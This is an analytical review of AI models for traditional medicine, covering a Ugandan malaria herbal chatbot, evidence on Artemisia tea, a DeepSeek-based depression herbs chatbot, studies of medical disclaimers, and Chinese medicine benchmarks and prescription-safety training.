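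The researchers turned the corpus into 812 prompts with approved responses, used LoRA to fine-tune a model they call GPT-NeoX-1.3B on them, and added retrieval. They may have meant GPT-Neo, which the research group EleutherAI released with 1.3 billion weights in 2021, since its GPT-NeoX model, released in 2022, has 20 billion. GPT-Neo had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Like AyurParam, the adapted model is small enough to run offline at low cost, and it answers in under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

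The Ugandan training set has only 812 examples, about twelve for each of the corpus's 69 entries. Ajibade and colleagues had more than 36,000 for their Nigerian pregnancy model. The 38 plants are also a small share of the about 126 species that Ugandan communities take for malaria, according to *A review of efficacy and safety of Ugandan anti-malarial plants* (Angupale, Tusiimire and Ngwuluka, 2023).

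### What its scores measure

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Response accuracy | 0.86 |
| Relevant passages among the first three retrieved | 0.81 |
| Share of all relevant passages found in the first five | 0.77 |
| Cultural authenticity, as rated by experts | 4.3 out of 5 |
| Safety compliance when a question describes danger signs | 0.94 |
| Fabrication rate, base model | 28% |
| Fabrication rate, fine-tuned model with retrieval | 9% |
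| Transfer between communities | 0.69 |

The 86% accuracy score is most likely the share of answers that agreed with the corpus. None of the scores measures whether the herbal treatments work.

The retrieval scores show that about one in five passages in the top three results was irrelevant, and that the search missed nearly a quarter of the relevant passages even when it returned five. A missed passage matters most if it contains a warning, because the answer may then give the recipe without the warning.

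The authenticity score depends on who the experts were and what they looked for. For *Medicinal plants traditionally used for management of malaria in rural communities*, Bunalema, Ocan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 102 traditional practitioners in four parts of Uganda. Some said that mosquitoes transmit malaria, while others blamed poor hygiene, stagnant water or body contact. An answer that attributed malaria to body contact could be authentic and still lead a family to neglect its mosquito nets.

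The most impressive result is the fall in fabrication from 28% to 9%, but the comparison doesn't show why it fell. The researchers credit retrieval, yet they compared a base model without retrieval or fine-tuning to a system with both. To separate the two effects, they would need to test the base model with retrieval and the fine-tuned model without it. If the base model with retrieval also fabricated about 9% of the time, fine-tuning on the 812 examples would have added nothing on this measure.

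The base model is also easy to beat. Someone in Kampala with a phone would more likely ask a large commercial chatbot. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, experts scored answers to health questions from Rwanda on 11 criteria. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5, well above local clinicians, and still scored higher than the clinicians when answering in Kinyarwanda. These results cover frontline care in general and don't measure knowledge of Ugandan plants, but they suggest that a large commercial model would be a better comparison than one with 1.3 billion weights.

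The transfer score of 0.69 measures how well knowledge from some communities applied to others. Prevention practices transferred better than herbal treatments, which were often specific to a district. This fits the surveys that Angupale and colleagues collected. The best-known malaria plants in Butebo County, in the east, included *Chamaecrista nigricans* and *Zanthoxylum chalybeum*. In Alebtong, in the north, *Clerodendrum umbellatum* was among the most common answers, and around the Sango Bay forest in the south people valued *Hallea rubrostipulata*. A remedy that a model repeats correctly can therefore still be wrong for the person asking, who may not recognise the plant or may pick a different one with the same name. A low transfer score may reflect real differences between communities, in which case the system should ask users where they live.

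### Danger signs and delay

Danger signs are symptoms that malaria is becoming life-threatening, such as convulsions, unconsciousness, or a child becoming unable to drink. The right response is to send the patient to a health facility immediately. If 0.94 is the share of cases in which the model did so, it would fail to refer 60 of every 1,000 such patients.

The real rate could be much better or worse, depending on how many cases the researchers used. If the model handled 47 of 50 cases correctly, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 98%, or from roughly 20 to 160 failures per 1,000.

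A perfect score on the danger-sign test would also leave most of the problem unsolved, because danger signs appear late. According to the treatment page of WHO's *Global Malaria Programme*, patients should get effective medicine within 24 hours of the start of fever, after a blood test confirms malaria. A child who has had a fever since this morning and is still playing has no danger signs, but needs a blood test today. If a parent asks about this child and the model describes how to boil leaves, the danger-sign test will not count that answer as a failure.

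Mousa, Al-Taiar and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of delayed treatment of uncomplicated P. falciparum malaria*, pooled records of 3,989 patients with severe malaria and 5,780 with uncomplicated malaria from 13 studies in eight countries, including Uganda. They compared how long patients had been ill before reaching a health facility. Among children who arrived after more than 24 hours, the odds of having severe rather than uncomplicated malaria were 1.33 times as high as among those who arrived sooner. The association was much stronger for severe malarial anaemia, in which the infection destroys so many red blood cells that the patient may need a transfusion. The odds were 2.79 times as high after two to three days, and 5.46 times as high after more than a week.

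If delay causes all of this difference, treating everyone within the first day would have prevented about 43% of the severe anaemia cases among children in the study areas. The records can't prove this, because families who arrive late may differ in other ways, such as being poorer, though the researchers checked whether distance to the hospital and caregivers' education could explain the result. The data also leave out people who died at home, which could make delay look less dangerous than it is.

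The practitioners whom Bunalema and colleagues interviewed recommended taking herbal medicines for three to seven days. A patient who completes such a course before seeking a test has waited about as long as the patients in whom Mousa and colleagues linked delay to severe anaemia. The harm comes from waiting, so drinking a herbal tea on the way to the clinic is much less harmful. Mousa and colleagues cite national surveys in which only 37% of feverish children were taken to a trained provider. If the Ugandan model's cultural familiarity helped it persuade more parents to get a same-day test, it would be valuable even if none of its herbs worked. The developers could measure how often it encourages testing by asking it about ordinary fevers and counting the answers that recommend a test before anything else.

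### From a record of use to a recommendation

*Exploring Antimalarial Herbal Plants across Communities in Uganda Based on Electronic Data* gathers survey findings in a table that lists each plant's local name, the part people use, how they prepare it, the dose, and whether anyone has investigated its effect on malaria. One entry is *Justicia anselliana*, known locally as *kwiniini omuganda*, a name that seems to borrow the word "quinine". People boil the leaves or twigs and drink the liquid. The table has "dose not specified" under dose and "no record" under investigation.

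Suppose a developer turns this row into a training example. The prompt might be "What can I take for malaria?", and the approved response "Boil the leaves of *kwiniini omuganda* and drink the liquid." Everything in the response comes from the row, but the developer has left out that the row reports what some people do and that there is no record of a test. The example turns a description of a community's practice into an instruction to a patient, without any new evidence about the plant.

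The patient will then want to know how much to drink. Two nearby rows, for *Justicia betonica* and *Thunbergia alata*, give about 120 ml every eight hours for a week. A language model fills gaps with whatever is probable, so it might well give that dose for *Justicia anselliana* too. Such an error is hard to notice because the dose is a real one for another plant. Names can cause the same confusion. The table gives *kigagi* as the local name for two species of aloe, with a dose for only one. Asking practitioners might not settle the dose, since those in Bunalema and colleagues' survey ranged from 5 ml to 500 ml three times a day.

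*Justicia betonica* gives developers a reason to doubt that the most popular plants are the ones that work. It was among the five plants practitioners mentioned most often in that survey, but it came second from last when Angupale and colleagues ranked 41 Ugandan plants by laboratory evidence. Their system awards points for killing parasites in a dish, suppressing infection in mice, and low toxicity in rats. An untested plant gets no points, so a low score may mean that the plant has had little testing.

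Of about 126 plant species, Angupale and colleagues found enough data on efficacy and safety to score 41, and only five had reached clinical studies. One of these studies, on turmeric, was mainly about how well the body absorbs the plant's active compound. The publishers retracted a trial of another plant, *Artemisia afra*, because of irregularities in the data. That leaves three plants with clinical results on malaria. In trials of two of them, sweet wormwood and bitter leaf, parasites often returned after patients had begun to feel better.

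A weak malaria remedy can earn a good reputation partly because patients can feel better without effective treatment. Adults who have had malaria many times are partly immune, and their symptoms may ease while parasites remain in the blood. Many fevers that people call malaria have another cause and pass without treatment. In both cases, the patient drinks the herb, feels better, and sincerely tells a researcher that it worked.

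Scientific reviews can mislead a model too. Angupale and colleagues suggest combining sweet wormwood and bitter leaf with *Microglossa pyrifolia*, a plant that is very potent in the laboratory but toxic to the liver. They argue that this toxicity shows the plant reaches the liver, where it might kill surviving parasites. But *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most African malaria, does not lie dormant in the liver after it has moved into the blood, so when an infection returns, the parasites have almost certainly survived in the blood. The reviewers present the mixture as an idea for careful research, but a model trained on the passage could easily present it as a recipe.

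A developer can prevent much of this by keeping every column. An answer about *Justicia anselliana* could then state that some Ugandans drink a decoction of it for malaria, that the surveys record no dose and no tests, and that anyone with a fever should have a blood test the same day. Such an answer would be safer than the bare recipe and more faithful to the source.

### Artemisia as a drug and as a tea

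Sweet wormwood, *Artemisia annua*, is the best argument for taking records of use seriously. It is native to Asia, but Ugandans now grow it, and the practitioners in Bunalema and colleagues' study mentioned it more often than any plant except bitter leaf and aloe vera. A WHO (2019) background paper for its malaria advisers recounts the plant's history. In 1967 China launched a secret military project, Project 523, to find new malaria drugs. Its scientists went through more than 2,000 old recipes and tested extracts of more than 100 plants on infected rodents. Sweet wormwood extracts gave inconsistent results. Herbs were usually boiled, but a recipe from the year 341 prescribed sweet wormwood juice prepared with cold water. The chemist Tu Youyou realised that heat might be destroying the active ingredient. An extract made with ether at low temperature was highly effective, and in 1972 the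 researchers identified the active compound, artemisinin.

A model that exactly reproduced the usual method would have given instructions to boil the plant. The old text helped researchers decide where to look, but they still needed years of laboratory work and trials to develop a treatment. Doctors now combine a more potent derivative of artemisinin with a longer-lasting drug that kills the remaining parasites. In studies between 2010 and 2017, three of these artemisinin-based combination therapies (ACTs) had average efficacy rates above 98%. A full course costs less than two dollars to procure.

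Promoters of the tea usually recommend pouring a litre of boiling water over 5 grams of dried leaves and drinking the tea over the day, for seven days. In laboratory tests with 5 or 9 grams of leaves, a litre of tea contained between 8 and 117 mg of artemisinin, depending on the plants and the preparation. Doctors usually gave 10 mg of pure artemisinin per kilogram of body weight a day, or 600 mg for a 60 kg adult. Even the strongest tea would supply only about a fifth of that. The body also breaks artemisinin down faster with each dose, so the amount in the blood falls during the week.

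The trials in WHO's review gave very different results:

| Trial | Treatment | Patients with parasites at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo, 2001 (day 35) | Tea, 5 g of leaves per litre | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| | Tea, 9 g per litre | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| | Quinine | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Tanzania, 2002–03 (day 28) | Tea, 5 or 9 g per litre | 9 of 10 |
| | Sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine | 5 of 8 |
| Benin (day 28) | Tea, 12 g per litre | 0 of 108 |
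| DR Congo, 2015, later retracted (day 28) | *A. annua* tea | 9 of 248 (4%) |
| | *A. afra* tea | 25 of 223 (11%) |
| | Artesunate-amodiaquine, an ACT | 310 of 472 (66%) |

The 2001 trial shows why people believe in the tea. According to Angupale and colleagues, 77% of the patients who drank the weaker tea were cured by day 7. Four weeks later, two thirds of that group had parasites in their blood. A chatbot that relied on survey or trial data from the first week would present the tea as effective.

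The Benin trial is the strongest result in the tea's favour, but it had no comparison group, and 22 of the 130 patients who enrolled did not complete it. The large Congolese trial appeared to show that tea was far better than the standard drug. WHO doubted this because seven other studies in the same country had found the drug at least 95% effective, and because *A. afra* contains no artemisinin. The journal has since retracted the trial, but copies and summaries remain in circulation, so a language model's training data, or an old library it retrieves from, may include the result without the retraction.

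Caveats can be lost when a finding is repeated, as with a Ugandan trial that randomly assigned 132 workers on a flower farm to drink either sweet wormwood tea or ordinary tea once a week. Over nine months, 12 people in the wormwood group and 26 in the other had more than one episode of malaria. Angupale and colleagues describe this as a 55% reduction in risk. WHO adds that researchers followed only 84 of the workers for the full nine months, and that 36% of the wormwood group but only 19% of the others slept under bed nets at the start. The tea, the nets or both may have reduced malaria in the wormwood group.

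Supporters of the tea also argue that other compounds in the plant strengthen artemisinin, so that the whole leaf acts as a natural combination therapy. Some animal experiments support this. In response, WHO cites an experiment on plants bred to lack either artemisinin or flavonoids, the compounds supporters most often credit. In the laboratory, extracts without flavonoids worked as well as ordinary ones, while extracts without artemisinin had almost no effect. The supporters' practical argument is stronger. ACTs are sometimes unavailable, expensive or fake, and a person two days from a clinic may have only the tea. It might give them more time to get there, but by relieving symptoms quickly it could also lead them to turn back.

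WHO's *The use of non-pharmaceutical forms of Artemisia* (2019) does not support any use of the plant material against malaria, including teas, tablets and capsules, and WHO's current treatment page keeps that position. One reason is that widespread tea drinking could speed up resistance to the drugs that everyone depends on, because weak doses kill the most sensitive parasites and spare the hardier ones. A chatbot that recommended the tea to thousands of users would add to this risk even if none of them came to harm. A chatbot should be willing to explain the plant's history, but it should also say that the tea contains too little artemisinin and direct the user to a malaria test and artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT).

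### Zou's chatbot for depression

Zou (2025), in *The Application of Large Language Models on Major Depressive Disorder Support*, presents a website about African medicinal plants with a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Zou adapted the model with a prompt that covers six plants, their supposed mechanisms, the clinical evidence and the dangers, and that instructs the model always to mention safety when discussing treatment. Zou did no fine-tuning and describes no retrieval.

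The prompt sorts the plants into four roles. The primary agent is *Griffonia simplicifolia*, a West and Central African plant whose seeds contain 5-HTP, which the body converts into serotonin. *Leonotis leonurus* (lion's tail) and *Aframomum melegueta* support it, while *Artemisia afra* and *Mucuna pruriens* regulate the response. *Ocimum gratissimum*, the relative of basil that Congolese villagers use for influenza, is supposed to improve absorption. With these roles, the chatbot can explain how to combine herbs "for optimal therapeutic effects".

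Zou names no African tradition that uses this scheme, which closely resembles the roles of sovereign, minister, assistant and envoy that Chinese physicians assign to the herbs in a formula. The plants come from different parts of the continent, and nothing in the paper indicates that any healer combines them. Zou writes that African healers treat depression with spiritual counselling, ritual and changes in a person's life as well as herbs, and that they may see its cause in spiritual imbalance or lost social ties. The prompt includes little of this and describes the plants' effects in terms of brain chemistry. The system is therefore not very faithful to the traditions it is meant to honour.

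The combination could also be dangerous if Zou's account of the plants is right. *Griffonia* supplies the raw material for serotonin. Zou writes that *Leonotis* slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, and that *Artemisia afra* may inhibit monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks serotonin down. Doctors avoid combining drugs that have these last two effects because together they can cause serotonin syndrome, which ranges from tremor to fatal overheating. Zou warns about taking the herbs with prescribed antidepressants but not about taking them together.

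Zou reports no test of the chatbot. The paper's "Evaluation and Assessment" section lists features such as round-the-clock availability and "information accuracy", but no test questions, users or clinicians. Nobody has shown that the chatbot repeats even its own prompt correctly. Its temperature, which controls how much the wording varies at random, is 0.7, so the same question can produce different answers.

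The medical claims are no better supported. For *Leonotis leonurus*, Zou describes a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial in which 60 people with mild to moderate depression improved over eight weeks. Zou gives no authors, year or journal for the trial in the text, and nothing in the reference list matches it. Readers therefore cannot check the trial, but the chatbot's prompt includes clinical evidence, so the chatbot may present it to users as established fact. Zou also classes leonurine, the plant's supposed active compound, as a diterpene, although it is an alkaloid.

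For *Griffonia*, Zou relies on a meta-analysis of 15 studies with more than 500 participants, in which 5-HTP did better than a placebo. Zou gives no citation for this either, but concedes that many of the studies had weak methods. A Cochrane review by Shaw, Turner and Del Mar (2002) was far more cautious. Only two of the 108 trials of 5-HTP and the related substance tryptophan were good enough to include, with a total of 64 patients.

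Zou states that all the content comes from peer-reviewed literature and traditional knowledge. None of the 13 references is a clinical trial of any of the six plants. The description of 5-HTP cites a 1993 study by Heiden and colleagues of an enzyme from a methane-producing microbe. The reference for *Ocimum gratissimum* is about its effect on bacteria. A sentence about screen readers for blind users cites a paper by Liebschner and colleagues on software for working out molecular structures. Mismatches like these are typical of references inserted by a language model, but they don't prove that a model inserted these.

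Zou's treatment of missing evidence is the most worrying part. Zou notes that few safety data exist for pregnancy and breastfeeding, and sensibly advises women to consult a health-care provider. Zou then writes that the "lack of safety data should not be interpreted as evidence of harm". This is true, but it isn't evidence of safety either, and a pregnant woman deciding whether to take a herb needs to hear both. Zou's safety section also omits concerns, mentioned in WHO's review, that some compounds in *Artemisia afra* may damage the heart and nervous system.

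Zou suggests that the faster effect of herbs, particularly 5-HTP, may be especially valuable for people with severe depression "who cannot wait for conventional treatments to take effect". Such people may be suicidal. They need urgent professional care, and taking a supplement with uncertain benefits could delay it, much as herbal advice could delay treatment for malaria. Zou acknowledges elsewhere that the chatbot can't monitor anyone or intervene in a crisis, and relies on disclaimers to send users to those who can.

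### Whether warnings change what users do

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, examined how people respond to such disclaimers. They recruited 115 people online, 91 of whom lived in Germany, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. They showed them 15 short chatbot conversations, three each about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. The researchers judged ten of the chatbot's answers accurate and five inaccurate. Seven of the 15 answers had a disclaimer. Participants rated on seven-point scales how accurate the advice was, how confident the chatbot sounded, and how likely they were to follow the advice and to seek a second opinion.

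Accuracy mattered most for trust, with participants trusting inaccurate answers about two points less on the seven-point scale. While 77% recognised that the chatbot was wrong to call heartburn harmless in every case, participants were worse at spotting other errors. When the chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, 36% considered the advice accurate, and 27% thought the same of its bad advice about chest pain.

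Cautious wording made little difference to the average confidence rating, which was about 4.9 for the eight answers that the researchers had labelled confident and about 5.0 for the seven they had labelled tentative. Adding "probably" to a herbal recommendation is therefore unlikely to make readers notice how weak the evidence is.

The results for disclaimers were mixed. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to 89% for answers without one. The 41% must be a mistake, because the article also reports that at most 21% of responses to the answers without a disclaimer were neutral and at most 16% disagreed, which would leave at least 63% in favour. With or without that figure, the two ranges overlap almost entirely.

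This doesn't prove disclaimers are useless. Six of the seven disclaimers came with accurate answers, while four of the five inaccurate answers had none. People may have wanted a second opinion on an answer without a disclaimer because they could tell it was wrong. The disclaimers also varied in wording, everyone saw the conversations in the same order, and participants reported what they would do in an imagined situation. The researchers call their findings exploratory, and the study can't show whether a disclaimer changes anyone's behaviour.

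The study does give developers of herbal chatbots a reason not to depend on disclaimers. The participants caught errors about complaints familiar to most adults, but few users could tell that a trial of *Leonotis* has no source, or that a dose belongs to another species of aloe. Users in Uganda may also respond differently from Europeans recruited through a website, particularly if the chatbot recommends a plant that their grandmother used.

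Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that fit the symptom and include what the user should do. In one of their chest-pain answers, the disclaimer came after a warning that the pain could be a heart attack and an instruction to call emergency services. For a feverish child, the equivalent would be an instruction to get a malaria test today, given before any herb is mentioned. Developers could test this approach by randomly giving some users that instruction and others a general disclaimer, then counting how many children in each group had a malaria test within 24 hours.

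## Chinese medicine models: licensing examinations and prescription safety

Chinese medicine is far better documented than Ugandan herbal medicine. It has classical texts, a national curriculum and a state licensing examination. *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's hospitals for traditional medicine add more than five billion electronic diagnosis and treatment records a year. Developers therefore have plenty of training material and a ready-made test. It is harder to interpret a good score on that test, or to determine whether a prescription that follows the tradition's own safety rules is safe.

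### From symptoms to a pattern

In Chinese medicine, two patients with the same biomedical diagnosis can receive different prescriptions. If endoscopy shows chronic gastritis in two people with stomach pain, a biomedical doctor would probably look for the same bacterium in each and might prescribe the same drugs. A practitioner of Chinese medicine asks when the pain comes, looks at the tongue and feels the pulse. The first patient has a bloated, shifting pain that gets worse after arguments, and a taut pulse. The practitioner concludes that the liver's qi is stagnant and prescribes herbs to move it. The second has a dull pain that eases with warmth and food, along with loose stools and a pale tongue. This suggests a weak spleen, so the practitioner prescribes different herbs to strengthen it. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* lists both patterns,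 and a third called stomach-yin deficiency, as forms of chronic gastritis.

This reasoning is called pattern differentiation, or syndrome differentiation. It leads from symptoms to a pattern, then to a treatment principle and a formula, which the practitioner adjusts at the next visit. A language model can be tested on any of these steps, but each test needs an answer key, and practitioners often disagree. *Beyond transparency* (Zheng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which different practitioners assigned different patterns to the same case. A model trained on such cases may learn the labellers' habits.

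### TCMQA and the questions that practitioners missed

Licensing examinations avoid most of this disagreement because each question has an official answer. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collects 38,279 five-option multiple-choice questions from a private set of practice examinations and from past licensing examinations on the web. About 6% of the questions have more than one right answer, and a model has to pick every right answer to score.

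Huang and colleagues tested 29 models with between 0.27 and 14.8 billion weights, mostly small enough to run on a user's own machine. Scores ranged from 18.95%, about what guessing would give, to 77.98% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 39.60%, while Qwen2-1.5B, an eighth of its size, scored 60.81%. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the Qwen models were trained on far more Chinese text. They also used Qwen2.5-14B to convert the original documents into questions and answers. If the model filled in any missing answers, the answer key would include its own output, which may have raised its score slightly.

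The researchers also recruited 101 licensed practitioners. Three of them independently answered each of 4,801 questions, and the majority was right on 64.94%. Nine models, all from the Qwen family, did better, and Qwen2-7B scored highest at 86.73%. The practitioners spent a median of only 23.5 seconds per question, and many had presumably taken the examination years earlier.

All three practitioners were wrong on 616 of the questions. Qwen2-7B scored 87.34% on those, against 86.73% on the whole subset. The difference amounts to about four questions, so the model found the questions that defeated every practitioner no harder than the others. In fact, its successes seem to have had nothing to do with theirs. If the two were unrelated, both would be right on 86.73% × 64.94% = 56.3% of the questions. The other combinations follow in the same way:

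| | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Only Qwen2-7B right | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Only the practitioners right | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Neither right | 4.8% | 4.7% |

One explanation for the strongest models' lead is that practitioners forget what they seldom use, whereas a model may retain obscure facts as well as familiar ones. The practitioners did worst on regulations (50.9%) and best on diagnosis and patterns (73.0%). The strongest models scored about the same in every subject, so they led by about 37 points on regulations but only about 15 on diagnosis and patterns.

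Another explanation is that the model was trained on these questions. Past exam papers are on the web, and Huang and colleagues do not report checking the training data for overlap. Questions that three professionals all miss are also the most likely to have a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong, a model that had memorised it would outscore someone who understood the subject.

Neither explanation quite accounts for the other models. All 29 showed the same flat pattern, including Gemma-3-12B, which can hardly have memorised the answer key. Garbled questions should cause errors by both practitioners and models, so some overlap in their errors would be normal. Every such comparison would also come out flat if a clerical mistake had matched the practitioners' records to the wrong questions. One model scored 17.5 points lower on the questions practitioners rated hardest than on those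 they rated easiest, which counts against a mix-up, though only 86 questions had the hardest rating. The practitioners' and models' answers are public, so others can check.

Whatever the cause, the 87.34% score is evidence of recall and very weak evidence of clinical skill. The examination did not require the model to question a patient, notice a gap in the patient's history, or change a prescription that had failed. The practitioners do these things at work, but the examination did not measure how well they do them either.

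### The case against licensing examinations as a test

In *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* (November 2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues criticise this whole approach. They accept that examinations are convenient, standardised and officially recognised, but identify four sources of bias. An examination question presents a complete list of symptoms, whereas a practitioner gathers them gradually and revises the diagnosis. Examinations also leave out much of a practitioner's work, such as adjusting treatment and explaining it to the patient. Old questions are probably in the training data. Examinations also reward one standard answer in a tradition that values individual judgement, so developers who chase high scores may gradually change what counts as Chinese medicine.

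The point about training data has the best evidence. Zhou and colleagues could not obtain complete training data for any of the models in the studies they reviewed, so nobody outside the companies can rule out leaks of test material. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Physician Expertise to Clinical Agents*, seem to have found one. They gave several models the cases of a well-known physician, Du Huaitang. In more than half of the cases, an older Chinese medical model called HuatuoGPT2-7B wrote exactly the prescription in the answer key but got almost everything else wrong. A model that had reasoned its way to the prescription would have got the diagnosis right too, so the most likely explanation is that Du's cases were in its training data.

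The argument about standard answers is weaker as an objection to testing models. China uses the same kind of examination to license people, so if it distorts the tradition, it does so with or without language models. Zhou and colleagues also concede that appealing to individual judgement is not evidence against standards, and that practitioners should still have to justify their interpretations and meet safety requirements. Their alternative includes simulated consultations that reveal information step by step, blinded review of prescriptions, images of the tongue, and eventually studies of patients. They have not yet worked out scoring rules or sample sizes, so it remains a proposal that other researchers would have to turn into a test.

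### Tests built on clinical cases

Some benchmarks go beyond examinations. MTCMB, from 2025, added diagnosis, prescription writing and other tasks, but about 6,000 of its 7,100 items are still examination questions, according to *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own benchmark has 25,620 items. Part of it uses 2,000 case records by renowned physicians. A model is given the patient's symptoms and signs and has to name the pattern, state the treatment principle and write the prescription with doses. It then answers multiple-choice questions with five options on the same cases.

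The scores for writing prescriptions are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's herbs that appear in the physician's prescription with the share of the physician's herbs that the model included. If each prescribes 12 herbs and four are the same, F1 is 33%. The table shows the best score by any of the 14 models.

| Task | Choosing from five options | Writing the answer, exact match | Writing the answer, lenient match |
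|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 86.9% | 11.9% | 22.9% |
| Treatment principle | 80.4% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| Prescription | 90.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |

The best model scored 95.5% on licensing questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that models recognise Chinese medicine better than they practise it. This is probably true, but the size of the gap is misleading. As they acknowledge, one case can have several legitimate patterns and treatments, and their answer key contains only one physician's choices. A second excellent physician might also match only a third of the herbs. Unless other physicians write prescriptions for the same cases, nobody can tell whether 32.7% agreement on herbs is poor or about as high as physicians would reach with each other.

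The lenient match can accept wrong answers because it requires only that an answer's Chinese characters overlap with the key's with an F1 of at least 0.7. The usual names for "deficiency of both qi and yin" and "deficiency of both qi and blood" have four characters each and share three, which gives an F1 of 0.75. The scoring would therefore accept one for the other, although a practitioner would treat them with different herbs.

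Hua and colleagues also report results on the 400 hardest items for each task, where the best score falls to 20.3% for writing prescriptions and 56.8% for choosing them. They picked these items because the same 14 models had done badly on them, so a large drop was guaranteed. The subset will be more informative about new models.

*A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents TCM-BEST4SDT, which deals better with the problem of several right answers. It has 300 clinical cases and 300 questions on basic knowledge, ethics and content safety. The researchers judge a model's answer to each case on 14 points, including the pattern, the cause, the formula, how to prepare it and how to adjust it if symptoms change. They ask each multiple-choice question three times with the options shuffled, and a single-answer question counts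 as correct only if the model is right all three times.

The team trained a separate model to score prescriptions. For each of about 10,000 patterns, experts rated how well six candidate prescriptions suited it. Trained on these ratings, the scoring model can give a high score to a good prescription that no physician in the dataset wrote. However, its scores depend on the experts' view of a good match, and the paper doesn't test how often it agrees with experts on new prescriptions. The team built the scoring model from Qwen3-14B, so the six Qwen3 models it graded may have had an advantage.

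Most of the specialised Chinese medicine models did worse on TCM-BEST4SDT than several general models, but ShizhenGPT-32B, a larger specialised model, beat general models. As with AyurParam, fine-tuning seldom made up for a small base model.

TCM-BEST4SDT also covers forbidden combinations of herbs, pregnancy, toxicity, heavy metals and whether the species is correct, all of which matter more to a patient than the name of the pattern. Like LingLanMedBench, it compares models' answers with what experts wrote. Neither benchmark includes data on whether the patients in the cases recovered because of their treatment.

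### The Eighteen Incompatibilities and Nineteen Antagonisms

Chinese medicine has its own rules about dangerous mixtures. The Eighteen Incompatibilities, which students have learned as a rhyme since about the thirteenth century, forbid combining some herbs with licorice, others with aconite, and others with a plant called li lu. One forbidden pair is licorice and gan sui, a strong purgative. The Nineteen Antagonisms, from a later rhyme, forbid pairs such as ginseng and wu ling zhi, the dried droppings of flying squirrels.

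Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, built these rules into the training of models that write prescriptions. Their program gives every prescription a safety score of 1, then subtracts 0.5 for each pair from the Eighteen Incompatibilities, 0.3 for each pair from the Nineteen Antagonisms and 0.1 for each herb classed as highly toxic. They took 37,098 prescriptions with a perfect score and made a bad copy of each by adding a forbidden herb, such as gan sui where the original contained licorice. They then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights to make the good version more probable relative to the bad one. People normally choose the better answer for this method, but here the researchers used the rules instead.

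The team then used 53 prompts to try to provoke ten models into breaking the rules. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B did best, with its violation rate falling from 11.5% to 3.8%. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose from 13.2% to 18.9%, and Phi-3-Mini still broke the rules 38.6% of the time. Several of these rates don't match a whole number of answers out of 53, so they may be averages of repeated runs.

Chen and colleagues write that their fine-tuned models broke the rules less often than all the untuned models they compared. This is incorrect, because in their table BenTsao, a Chinese medical model from 2023, had a rate of 19.8%, lower than either of the two Mistral models. The paper's main claim is that the 7-billion-weight Mistral model beats GPT-5 on all three measures. On safety, its rate was 27.1% against 28.5% for GPT-5, a difference of less than one prompt out of 53.

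The researchers admit that checking prescriptions after the model has written them is simpler and more reliable. A program can check the finished prescription against the list and catch every forbidden pair whose names it recognises, while training only makes such pairs less likely. Safety counts for just 10% of the team's measure of prescription quality, so combining licorice with gan sui lowers a prescription's score by 0.05 points out of 1, whereas a safety veto would reject it outright.

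### Are the rules facts?

Chen and colleagues call the rules "deterministic pharmacological facts", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Their main source is a 2013 study by Long and colleagues, who used a computer to compare the forbidden pairs with other herbs by their place in a network of formulas and their chemical properties. They found differences and concluded that the rules probably have a scientific basis. This is a reason to test the pairs, but it doesn't show that any particular pair harms people. In animal experiments on licorice and gan sui, the results have depended on the dose and the proportions, so the rule against combining them holds at most under some conditions.

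Chinese physicians have never fully agreed on the rules either. The *Synopsis of the Golden Chamber*, written around the year 200 and still a standard text, contains one formula that combines gan sui with licorice and another that combines aconite with pinellia. The later rhyme forbids both pairs, so a model that correctly reproduced either formula would lose half of its safety score. By following the rhyme where it conflicts with the classic, the developers took a side in an old dispute.

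The penalties are also hard to justify medically. A prescription loses 0.1 points for containing raw aconite, which can stop the heart on its own, but loses 0.5 for containing a forbidden pair, even if no one has shown that the pair is harmful.

There is still a good case for enforcing the rules. Some of the herbs are dangerous, patients usually lose little when a physician picks a substitute, and the official Chinese pharmacopoeia advises against the combinations. A developer can block the combinations as a precaution without telling users they are proven harmful. The greater risk is that everyone assumes a prescription is safe because it passed the check.

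### Aristolochic acid, a danger the rules missed

In 1990 a slimming clinic in Brussels added two Chinese herbs to its capsules. One was supposed to be *Stephania tetrandra* (fang ji in Chinese), but patients received *Aristolochia fangchi* (guang fang ji) instead. In 1993 Vanherweghem and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that nine women who had followed the clinic's regimen had rapidly developed severe kidney scarring. Doctors eventually identified more than 100 such patients, many of whom needed dialysis or a transplant.

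The plant contains aristolochic acid. Kidney cells absorb it, and many die and leave scar tissue. Enzymes also convert the acid into a reactive form that attaches to DNA, mainly to the base adenine. When the cell copies its DNA, it tends to misread the damaged spot, so that an A–T pair becomes a T–A pair. This mutation is otherwise rare, so finding many copies of it in a tumour suggests exposure to the acid. Nortier and colleagues (2000) examined 39 of the Belgian patients who had their failed kidneys and ureters removed as a precaution. Eighteen already had cancer of the urinary tract, and every tissue sample they analysed contained DNA with the compound attached.

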